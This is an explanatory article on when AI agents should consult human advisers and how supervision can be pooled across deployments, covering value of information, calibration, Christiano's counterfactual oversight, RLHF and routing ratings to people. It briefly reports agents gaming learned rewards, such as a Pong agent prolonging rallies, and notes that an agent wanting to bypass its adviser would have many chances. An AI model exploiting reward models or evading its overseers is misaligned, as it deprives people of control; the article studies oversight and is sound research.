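# When AI systems should ask people for advice, and how supervision from many deployments can be pooled

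## What asking a person costs, and what pooling supervision means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing code, booking travel or driving a car. Agents usually work from incomplete instructions. A request to book a flight to London might not include the budget, the departure time or whether the traveller minds layovers, and even a very capable model cannot be sure of these details without being told. The agent can guess and act, or it can first ask an adviser: the user, a specialist, or an employee in a control room. Asking takes the adviser's time and can delay the work, so an agent that asked about everything would be little help.

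Companies often run the same agent for many people at once. Each running copy, with its own user, vehicle or organisation, is a deployment. Pooled supervision means that the developer combines people's answers, corrections, ratings or reactions from many deployments and uses them to change how all of them behave. Pooling affects when an agent should ask, because a question that takes too much effort to be worth asking for one deployment can be worthwhile if a thousand can use the answer.

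### What a question uses up

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one person, and separates four costs. The first accrues for each period a task stays unfinished, and is higher for urgent tasks. The second is the interruption from notifying the person, whether or not they reply. The third is the time the person spends answering. The fourth is for the alternative to asking, searching old records for the answer, which uses computing and may fail. The model treats notification and answering separately because an agent can keep searching after it has asked. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question, so the person is interrupted but doesn't spend time answering.

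The delay from asking can be smaller than it looks. An agent with plenty of work that does not depend on the answer may do best to ask early and carry on while the person replies. But each question also holds up other agents' questions, a delay that can't be measured from any one task. Wang and colleagues proved that no ranking computed agent by agent is optimal, because the right question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue.

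For programmers, the interruption may be the largest burden of being asked a question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. A question that takes twenty seconds to answer can therefore use up half an hour. Supervision also burdens people who are happy with the result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, half of the respondents (101 of 203) both agreed that coding agents cut their workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding.

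A simple count of questions misses much of what they demand of the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures this demand by giving each question one point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance if the user had already answered it. A language model does the scoring. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the score about which took more effort in 75% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is well above chance but short of reliable. In customer-service tasks with simulated users, limiting agents to one to three questions cut the score by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers cut the score by another 13%.

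### The value of information

The other side of the comparison is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the agent learns the answer before it acts. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the theory for statistical experiments in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restates it in easy-to-follow notation for agents built on language models.

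The agent does not know the true state of affairs, θ, such as which flight the user wants. Its belief b gives each possible θ a probability b(θ). Write U(θ, a) for how good action a turns out to be when θ is true. The best that the agent can expect if it acts at once is

V(b) = the maximum, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over every possible θ. Now suppose that the agent considers a question. Each possible answer y would move it to a new belief b′, and it would then pick the best action for that belief. It cannot know in advance which answer will come, so it averages over them:

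expected value after the answer = Σ p(y) V(b′)

where p(y) is the probability of answer y. The value of information is this second quantity minus V(b). The agent should ask when the difference exceeds the cost of asking.

An agent must choose between two actions and is right to be 95% sure of the first. A mistake loses it 100, so its expected loss from acting alone is 5, and V(b) is −5. Its adviser is wrong 2% of the time. There is a 93.2% chance that the adviser will confirm the first action, which reduces the agent's chance of error to about 0.1%. There is a 6.8% chance that the adviser will name the second action. The agent should then switch, even though it will be wrong in 28% of those cases. Averaged over both answers, the expected loss is 2. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 3, which makes it worthwhile at a cost of 2 but not at a cost of 4.

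The whole saving comes from the 6.8% of questions in which the adviser disagrees. In the rest, the adviser spends time confirming what the agent was about to do. If no possible answer would change the agent's action, the question has no value, however uncertain the agent is.

Howard imagined a clairvoyant who is never wrong, to find the most that any source of information could be worth. In the example a clairvoyant would save 5, so advice is worth at most 5 to a single deployment, whoever the adviser is. In Howard's own example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, because the company can use it to decide whether it wins. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the two values added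 together. An agent that assesses questions one at a time, as in the rule of Dong and colleagues, can therefore pass over two questions that would have been worth asking as a pair.

The subtraction also needs a common unit, a condition Raiffa and Schlaifer discuss at length. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of a user's attention are as bad as one wrong booking. Zhang and colleagues don't set that number, because users differ, and instead report reward and attention separately.

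### Thresholds that move with the stakes

Interface software used this reasoning long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, described LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program that helped people schedule meetings. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared an appointment without asking, whichever had the highest expected utility.

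As an invented example, suppose a correct guess, whether to act or to stay silent, is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants help, because it bothers the user. LookOut should then stay silent when the probability that the user wants help is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted question might be worth only 0.5 while a wanted one is still worth 0.8, and the range in which asking is best shrinks to roughly 38–71%. Horvitz let users set the utilities, or the two thresholds, themselves. He also found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so he made LookOut wait longer for those messages.

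A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure", cannot adjust like this. With an adviser who is wrong 2% of the time and a question that costs 2, the right threshold depends heavily on what a mistake would cost:

| Loss from a mistake | What asking saves if the agent is 95% sure | Confidence below which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 78% |
| 100 | 3 | 96% |
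| 1,000 | 30 | 97.8% |

An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 96% will bother people about trivial decisions, but will stay silent at 97% even when 1,000 is at stake. Dong and colleagues make the same objection and add that developers have to retune the threshold by hand for each task and cost of asking.

### Why the agent's confidence has to be right

All of these sums start from the agent's own estimate that it is 95% likely to be right, and correct arithmetic cannot make up for an error in that estimate. Calibration is the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right, so a calibrated agent that reports 95% is right in 95 out of 100 such cases. If the agent reports 99% when the truth is 95%, it will trust itself over an adviser who is wrong 2% of the time, conclude that no answer could change its action, and never ask. It then misses a saving of 3 each time.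 If it reports 90% when the truth is 95%, it will value an answer at 8 when the answer is worth only 3, and may ask when it should not.

Agents' stated confidence usually seems to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three produced figures consistently above the actual success rate. The figures still helped to rank cases. A developer could use them to send the least certain tenth of cases to a person, but would need to correct them against real outcomes before multiplying them by a loss. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence, although combining the stated figure with repeated sampling of the model's answers can help.

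Models differ widely in this respect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions written for the purpose, and asked for a probability with each answer. Each model's score was the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that guessed at random among four options and stated a probability of 25% each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. The two best scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. The score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score from a model that is often right points clearly to misplaced confidence. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their successors may well do better. But the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among the newest, so a developer cannot assume that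 an upgrade improves calibration.

Checking whether an AI system's stated confidence matches its accuracy takes many outcomes. One deployment may see too few to tell whether answers marked "95% sure" are right 95% or 90% of the time. Combining outcomes from a thousand deployments can settle the question quickly, and is already a modest form of pooling.

### When one answer serves several deployments

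The question in the example was not worth asking because it cost 4 and saved only 3. If a second deployment faces the same choice and uses the same answer, it also saves 3, and the total saving of 6 exceeds the cost. With a thousand deployments, the same answer is worth 3,000. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe an earlier, similar case in which the director of a clinic must decide whether to adopt a new drug. They multiply the consequences by the number of patients the decision affects, so evidence about the drug becomes more valuable as that number grows.

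The person who answers a question does not necessarily benefit from it. With two deployments, the first user loses 4 by answering and gains 3, while the second user gains 3 without having to answer. The total is positive, so a developer that considers only the total will ask people questions even when answering leaves them worse off. Paying people for their answers is one solution.

Sharing an answer helps only if it is also right for the deployment that receives it. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents waiting for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both answers are right for that person's business but could easily be wrong for another. By contrast, a public software library behaves the same way for everyone who uses the same version.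 If an answer that doesn't fit always leads the second deployment to make the mistake that costs 100, copying is better than acting alone only when the answer fits at least 97% of the time.

Even an answer that fits every case can be wrong, and then every deployment copies the error. Suppose 1,000 deployments face the same choice, and any adviser's answer has a 2% chance of being wrong. If each deployment asks its own adviser, and the advisers err independently, about 20 deployments will go wrong. If all of them rely on one shared answer, the average is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that none goes wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. This is correlated error, in which many deployments make the same mistake at once because they share an answer or a model. The expected loss is the same in both arrangements, so the formula gives them the same value unless U includes the extra harm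 of everything failing together. That extra harm may be close to zero for misplaced calendar entries, but it is large when a thousand cars stop in the road at the same moment.

Errors can also be correlated before any deployment asks a person for advice. Deployments that run the same model tend to get the same case wrong, and one good answer can then correct them all.

Sharing an answer across deployments can also make it worthwhile to check that answer with more advisers. Suppose the developer asks three advisers and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time instead of 2%, which saves each deployment almost 1.9 more. At 4 each, the two extra questions are worth asking once five deployments use the answer. Independence is doubtful, though, because three advisers who look at the same misleading screen will probably make the same mistake.

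### What people supply, and how it spreads

An answer shows the agent what to do in one case, but someone has to stop what they are doing to give it. A person can also correct the agent without being asked, by taking over or redoing the work when they see it going wrong. A correction can show both where the agent went wrong and what to do instead, but only if someone was watching. A rating, such as a thumbs-up, indicates how good the output was but not what a better one would look like.

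Learning from behaviour takes the least effort from people, because they already keep, rewrite or delete suggestions as part of their own work. LookOut already learned this way, counting a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards. But behaviour is hard to interpret. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 39% of developers reported often getting plausible but incorrect output. Users who miss the error keep the output, just as they would if it were correct.

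The simplest way to pool supervision is a shared dataset. The developer stores what people supplied, and each deployment checks whether someone has already dealt with its case. A new entry can take effect at once, and staff can find and delete a bad one, but the dataset helps only when a new case closely matches a stored one. A shared reward model covers more cases. The developer trains a second model to predict how people would rate an output, then uses it to score outputs that no person has seen. The reward model reproduces people's mistakes along with their judgement, and an agent trained to get high scores can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates.

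The developer can also change the shared policy, which is the rule, usually a trained model, that maps a situation to an action. The developer trains it on the pooled records or the reward model's scores and sends the new version to every deployment. Each deployment can then use what was learned without looking anything up. But training takes too long to help a deployment that must act today. A wrong answer is also much harder to remove from a trained policy than from a dataset, because the developer has to train the model again instead of deleting a single entry.

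## Christiano's proposal: predict the overseer and consult rarely

Howard's value of information measures only how much an answer improves the decision at hand. Paul Christiano, then a PhD student in computer science at Berkeley, proposed a scheme in which the answer can arrive hours after the agent has acted, too late to affect that decision. The agent learns from these answers to predict what its adviser would say about the many decisions that nobody reviews.

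Christiano called the scheme a "human in the counterfactual loop" and developed it in blog posts from about 2015. The copies on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, are undated, but the idea was public by 30 September 2016, when *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) described a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project "Counterfactual Human Oversight".

### The biased coin

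Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* starts from three familiar kinds of supervision. The agent acts alone, or it does only what a person tells it to do, or it acts while a person watches and can overrule it. The last two take up someone's time whenever the agent is working. Christiano's alternative has the agent do the following each time it needs a person's judgement:

1. The agent flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example, heads has a probability of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
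2. If the coin lands heads, the agent sends the adviser the context of the decision and asks for a judgement, which may take minutes or hours. If it lands tails, the agent asks nobody.
3. Either way, the agent predicts what the adviser would say if the coin landed heads, and acts on that prediction as though it were the answer.

When a real answer arrives, the developer uses it to improve the predictions.

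Christiano points out that an agent that buys any asset it expects to be worth more tomorrow can make bad purchases, because the asset might be frozen or the purchase might cause legal trouble. A programmer would have to foresee each such problem and write an exception. An agent that predicts its adviser well would hold back because the adviser would object, even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

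The agent has to predict what the adviser will say if the coin lands heads. Nobody asks the adviser in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, so without that condition the most accurate forecast would be that the adviser will say nothing. Because the coin does sometimes land heads, the developer can check some of the forecasts against real answers.

This works only if the agent cannot tell in advance how the coin will land. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares the scheme with the usual approach, in which developers label some data, train a model and release it. Cases after release may differ from the training data, and the model may have learned coincidences in that data that no longer hold. With the coin, any live case can become a training case, and it is chosen only after the model has made its decision. The reviewed cases therefore cannot differ from the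 rest in any way the model could detect, and a model that does well on them must also do well, on average, on the rest. Dai's (2019) *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the idea in these more conventional terms.

### Why the probability never reaches zero

Christiano gives two reasons to keep consulting the overseer even if the predictions are good. The first is that a person who steps in once a century will have forgotten how to do the job. He considers this a weak constraint, because it applies to the person and not to each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and stay in practice by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a few a month.

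The second reason is training data. How much the agent needs depends on what else it knows. An AI system that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the person would object to dropping them, even without an example of a dropped box. A weaker system may have to consult its adviser regularly to predict anything useful. Christiano briefly mentions a form of pooled supervision, in which similar systems share this data, "potentially driving the per-system cost very low".

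Christiano expects an agent that predicts its adviser well to fail only when it makes a rare prediction error or when the adviser would have made the same mistake. Such an agent may even do better than a real adviser answering on the spot, because it predicts what that person would conclude after hours of thought. An agent that predicts poorly will miss problems that a person would have caught, but Christiano argues that it is still trying to do what its adviser would want. Its failures therefore come from poor judgement rather than different preferences.

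He also proposes a test of which kind a developer has. The developer records the circumstances of a decision, has people deliberate about it at length, and checks whether the AI system or a person under time pressure better predicts the outcome of that deliberation. If the AI system predicts it better, the case for putting a hurried person in charge of each decision becomes much weaker.

The proposal assumes that the agent cooperates. Christiano accepts that an agent that wanted to bypass its adviser would have many opportunities, and that the predictor is one more component that can fail. He considers the extra risk minor compared with the risks from the communication channel, the adviser's understanding and the code that acts on the answer.

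Long deliberation also delays judgements. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes between getting too few judgements for the money and getting them too late. The coin lets the agent keep working without waiting for a reply. But training that runs alongside this work is less effective when judgements arrive late, so the predictions improve less if an adviser takes a week to answer.

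### Ten million decisions

At Christiano's rate of one consultation per 100,000 decisions, an agent that makes 10 million decisions consults its adviser about 100 times. A dangerous situation that arises once per million decisions will occur 10 times, and the chance that the adviser sees any of the ten is about 0.01%.

Pooling helps a good deal, as the figures below show for systems that make 10 million decisions each and share every answer.

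| Systems | Times the situation arises | Total consultations | Chance that an adviser sees it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | about 10% |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | about 95% |

If each consultation takes ten minutes, the 100,000 consultations in the middle row would take about nine people a year of full-time work. Spread over 1,000 systems, that is under 17 hours of human time per system, which is not much for 10 million decisions.

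But the chance of review rises only because the situation arises more often. However many systems take part, the situation occurs 100,000 times on average before anyone reviews it. Pooling makes the first review happen sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of accidents before that review. This hardly matters for a clumsily worded email. But if a machine injures somebody in the situation, the agent has to predict the objection correctly without ever having seen it. Its success depends on how well the predictor generalises from other cases.

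### Choosing the questions

Christiano addresses this difficulty in another post on Arbital. He argues that a capable agent might need very little feedback to learn what people want, and that the firm lower limits on how often it must consult them come from trying to handle adversarial errors, which are failures in exactly the cases an opponent would pick. He replies that the developer can choose important cases to label, or generate especially informative new ones, instead of relying on chance.

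Kumar reports an example from Christiano that combines this approach with pooling. A phone alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call, which is unlike anything it has done before. Because the phone is unsure whether this was a good idea, it sends a record of the decision to an evaluator at Google. The evaluator studies the record and asks the owner how the interruption felt, and the phone learns from the answer when to interrupt in future.

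Suppose an agent can mark one decision in 1,000 as unfamiliar, and the marked decisions include nine of the ten dangerous ones. It can then send 1% of the marked decisions to its adviser and still make only 100 consultations. The chance that the adviser sees at least one dangerous case rises from 0.01% to about 9%, and with 1,000 systems it is practically certain. On average, the dangerous situation occurs about 110 times, rather than 100,000, before an adviser first reviews it.

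All of this depends on the agent finding the dangerous situation unfamiliar. If it is confidently wrong, it will mark none of the ten, and a developer who reviews only marked cases will never find out. When the agent chooses what to ask about, the reviewed cases are also no longer guaranteed to resemble the rest, although theorists have proved other guarantees for learners that choose when to ask.

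A developer can recover much of what the coin provided by giving every case some chance of review and correcting for the difference. Christiano shows how to do this for an agent in reinforcement learning. A model predicts the adviser's score, A′, and the agent receives that as its reward in every trial. In a random fraction ε of trials the adviser supplies the real score, A, and the agent also receives a correction of (A − A′)/ε. Its average reward is

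A′ + ε × (A − A′)/ε = A

which is the adviser's own score, even though the adviser is usually absent. Say the model predicts 0.9, the adviser would give 0.7, and ε is 1%. The agent receives 0.9 in 99 trials out of 100 and −19.1 in the other, which averages 0.7. The same division works if some cases have a higher chance of review than others, provided that no case has a chance of zero.

A reward of −19.1 is a very large signal to learn from, so Christiano suggests setting ε to roughly the size of the model's typical error. By that rule, consulting in 0.001% of trials suits only a model whose predictions are usually within about 0.00001 of the adviser's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Current predictors of human ratings are far less accurate than that, and Christiano gave the 0.001% figure for the coin as an illustration.

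### Why feedback on a model's own outputs does not keep

Developers can use a labelled photograph to train any number of models, because the correct label doesn't depend on the model. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains why ratings of a model's behaviour can't be reused in the same way. Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. If people score the system's own answers, it can learn to give useful answers that differ from what a person would write. Training it to imitate answers written by people would treat every other answer as equally wrong, and would force it to write as people do even where a plainer or more mechanical style would be clearer.

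Scores collected for a model's answers apply only to those answers. A new model writes different answers, which nobody has scored, and so does the old model once training has changed it. A model also affects the inputs it receives, because users respond to its particular mistakes with corrections and follow-up questions that would be rare in a conversation between people. The developer therefore needs on-policy data, produced by the current version of the model, and has to keep paying for it.

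Christiano lists three ways to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. The first is to train an evaluator, which developers now call a reward model, and let it score most of the outputs. The second is active learning, which asks people about the cases that seem likely to teach the system most. The third is semi-supervised learning, in which the system also learns from the much larger amount of data that nobody has rated. Christiano presented the last two as standard research problems, and the first as simple to describe but probably hard to make work.

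In the best circumstances, a system that uses active learning, choosing which questions to ask, needs far fewer answers than one that asks at random. For example, a system might have to find the temperature above which a machine is unsafe by asking an expert about temperatures it chooses. Each question about the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so ten answers reduce the uncertainty to about a thousandth of what it was. Random questions would need about a thousand answers to do the same. According to MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error in a case like this shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ with n chosen questions, but only as 1/n with random ones. The notes add that retraining a large model after every answer is impractical, so developers usually choose questions in batches. People's preferences are also not arranged along a line, and the expert is sometimes wrong,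 so active learning saves far fewer questions in practice.

### The 2017 experiment

About two years after the posts, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the first two remedies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed better behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds on a typical pair.

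The reward model assigned a number to each moment of behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, it predicted that a person would prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The prediction is 50% when the totals are equal and 88% when the first clip leads by 2. The researchers adjusted the reward model until these predictions fitted the answers, allowing for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. Meanwhile, the agent trained continuously to increase its predicted reward.

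People rated less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ones that could see the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal in most games, but in Qbert an agent that learned from real people never got past the first level. The method could also teach tasks that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

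The system chose its questions by training three reward models on different samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks, this gave worse results than picking pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and wrote that a system should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information in each answer. The three models may disagree strongly about a strange clip of a kind that a competent agent will never produce, even though an answer about that clip would have no practical value.

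The timing of the questions made a clearer difference. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips had shown nothing like this, so the reward model had not learned to penalize it. "Efficient feedback" describes this problem, which the researchers addressed by continuing to ask people about the agent's current behavior.

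By then people's answers cost only somewhat more than the computing. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. The researchers concluded that saving more of people's time was already worth less. That holds for clips that anyone can judge in seconds, but an expert may need an hour to assess a change to a large program, so saving time matters much more there.

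### Fewer comparisons for the same result

Language-model developers adopted the same method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips. The largest recent reduction in the number of comparisons needed comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Their baseline was the conventional method, which collects all its comparisons on answers from the original model, then fits a reward model and trains the language model on its scores. The new method updates both models after every 64 comparisons. Its reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, which the system uses to choose which pair of answers to submit for comparison.

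With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method performed as well as the conventional one did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the conventional one, a thousandfold reduction, but they did not run that experiment. They estimate that earlier work reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five.

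A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, made the comparisons instead of people. It picked between answers at random, according to the probabilities it gave them. This reasonably imitates inconsistent raters, but not tired or careless ones. In the 2017 robot tasks, answers from real people ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The tenfold saving also does not show how much the choice of questions contributes by itself, because part of it comes from learning continuously from the model's current answers, and part from a small adjustment to the reward that keeps performance from collapsing late in training.

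Researchers still disagree about which questions are the most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of answers that are nearly tied, reasoning that these are the most ambiguous, and gives a mathematical guarantee about how many labels this requires. But people may also find near-ties ambiguous. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people guided AI labelling of preferences, kept meeting pairs that even trained staff could not confidently decide. Language models labelling the data under people's guidance agreed with the reference labels on 87% of objective items but only 77% of subjective ones. A system that looks for near-ties may therefore use up its labelling budget on questions that have no stable answer. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies another weakness, which is that many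 selection methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and nobody has fully studied how good those are. It also notes that how useful a question is depends on who answers it.

### Which ratings should go to people

Developers increasingly use language models to rate items, and then have to decide which ones a person should still rate. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of work at Google, describes a loop in which a language model gives each item in a large pool one of two labels, a clustering step finds examples where the labels overlap, and experts judge only those. The largest reported reduction in training data was 10,000 times, with no loss of performance. The task was sorting items into two classes, where confusing cases are easier to find than in a comparison of two essays.

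*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes another method, *HyPER* (2025), which predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different combinations of human and AI ratings. It uses those predictions to decide which comparisons people should rate and which an AI should rate. The system can also ask another AI for advice. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), it sends pairs of responses that the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger language model and immediately uses the verdicts to train the policy. The reward model does not learn from these verdicts, so the system may have to consult the stronger model again when a similar pair comes up.

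Google DeepMind tested whether sending human raters only the hard items improves the ratings. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users, each with a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters.

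On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, people were instead more accurate than the AI rater, at about 71.3% against 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI rater's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. This produced about 30 more correct verdicts. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, each additional correct verdict took roughly two hours of human work. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which slightly overstates the gain, though a range of thresholds also improved accuracy.

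People did better when they saw the AI rater's search results and selected quotations with each sentence, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they tended to repeat its mistakes. In a later round with more experienced raters, the quotations made no significant difference, and people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than when working alone. Routing alone still raised overall accuracy, to 90.3%.

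Later attempts to repeat this on other tasks have mostly disappointed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, and people were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), with Jain as a senior author, found more room for improvement in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which covered 3,957 items, including lies told by AI systems, unsafe plans and biased answers. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but their errors only partly overlapped, so a router that always picked the right source would have scored 78.0%.

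No real router came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points below always using the people or the model, whichever was better overall. The confidence figures did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement within the human committee was higher for the right one 64% of the time. Calibration did not solve this, because a model's confidence can match its accuracy on average while being nearly the same for every answer.

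The two sets of results are compatible. Jain and colleagues had one task, an AI rater built for it and a confidence figure based on 50 attempts. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models found hard. They fitted rules to one set of items and applied them to another, which included two datasets absent from the first. A company with a single, stable rating task can reasonably hope for something like the DeepMind result, but one that wants a general rule for when to ask a person should expect much less.

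Replacing people with a second model looks even less promising. Shi and colleagues measured how much two sources' failures overlapped, on a scale where 1 means they always failed on the same items. The overlap was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. People can also share a model's biases, and *JABER* (2026) proposes a way to account for this while choosing each further check on a label by its expected loss.

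Routing by confidence has the same gap as the agent that marks only unfamiliar cases. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them were on sentences it rated confidently, which the rule would never have sent to anyone. Sending people a random tenth of the confident sentences would add 164 to the 280 that the rule already sends, and would include about a dozen of those mistakes. But ordinary raters were less accurate than the AI on confident sentences, so their disagreement alone would not show which of the two was wrong. The developer would need advisers who could spend hours on each case, as Christiano assumed.

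## A learner that asks a mentor in order to avoid catastrophe

Under Christiano's coin, the agent acts first and learns afterwards, so a dangerous situation can occur thousands of times before anyone reviews it. If the situation could kill somebody, the agent has to ask before it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out mathematically when an agent can avoid catastrophe without asking all the time.

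Most learning algorithms with a proof of good performance try every action to see what works. This assumes that the learner can make up for any mistake later, which is not true of a surgical robot. Three researchers at UC Berkeley use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. An agent that learns only by trial and error has no way to avoid such harm, because it can't know whether an untried action is excellent or ruinous before taking it. It needs an adviser, whom the researchers call a mentor.

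### The model

The agent works for T rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent receives an input x, a list of n numbers that describes its situation.
2. It either chooses an action itself or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. After a query, the agent takes the mentor's action.
3. The round has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far.

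The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who gets home safely knows there was no crash, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The mentor's answers are therefore the agent's only source of information.

The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs in all the rounds. Small risks add up over many rounds, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, while a mentor who is 99.999% safe has a 99% chance. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, which here is 0.62.

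Plaut and colleagues set the agent two goals. As T grows, its expected regret must shrink towards zero, and so must the share of rounds in which it queries the mentor. The second goal means the number of queries must be sublinear in T. An agent that asked √T times would meet it, asking in 10% of 100 rounds but only 0.1% of a million. The first goal is much stricter than the standard one, which requires only that average regret per round approach zero and so allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare.

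The total risk is lower when the developer plans a longer run, because the algorithm then uses more cautious settings from the first round. During any given run, the total can only rise or stay the same.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

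|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The first term is the payoff of doing what the mentor would do in this situation, and the second is the payoff of copying what the mentor did in a different situation. The constant L limits how quickly copying can become dangerous as the two situations become less similar.

A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. If the spots are otherwise alike, their cancer risks are probably close, so the same decision should suit both. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better measure would put the two spots far apart.

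### Why occasional questions are not enough

The first result is that, even with local generalization, any algorithm whose share of queries goes to zero has expected regret approaching 1 in some cases. In these cases, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole list of future inputs in advance.

The proof constructs such a case, in which each input is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. The researchers divide the range into equal sections, and in each section one action is always safe. The other is safe at the section's edges but becomes slightly risky towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the always-safe action can differ from section to section without breaking local generalization. An answer in one section then gives no information about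 any other.

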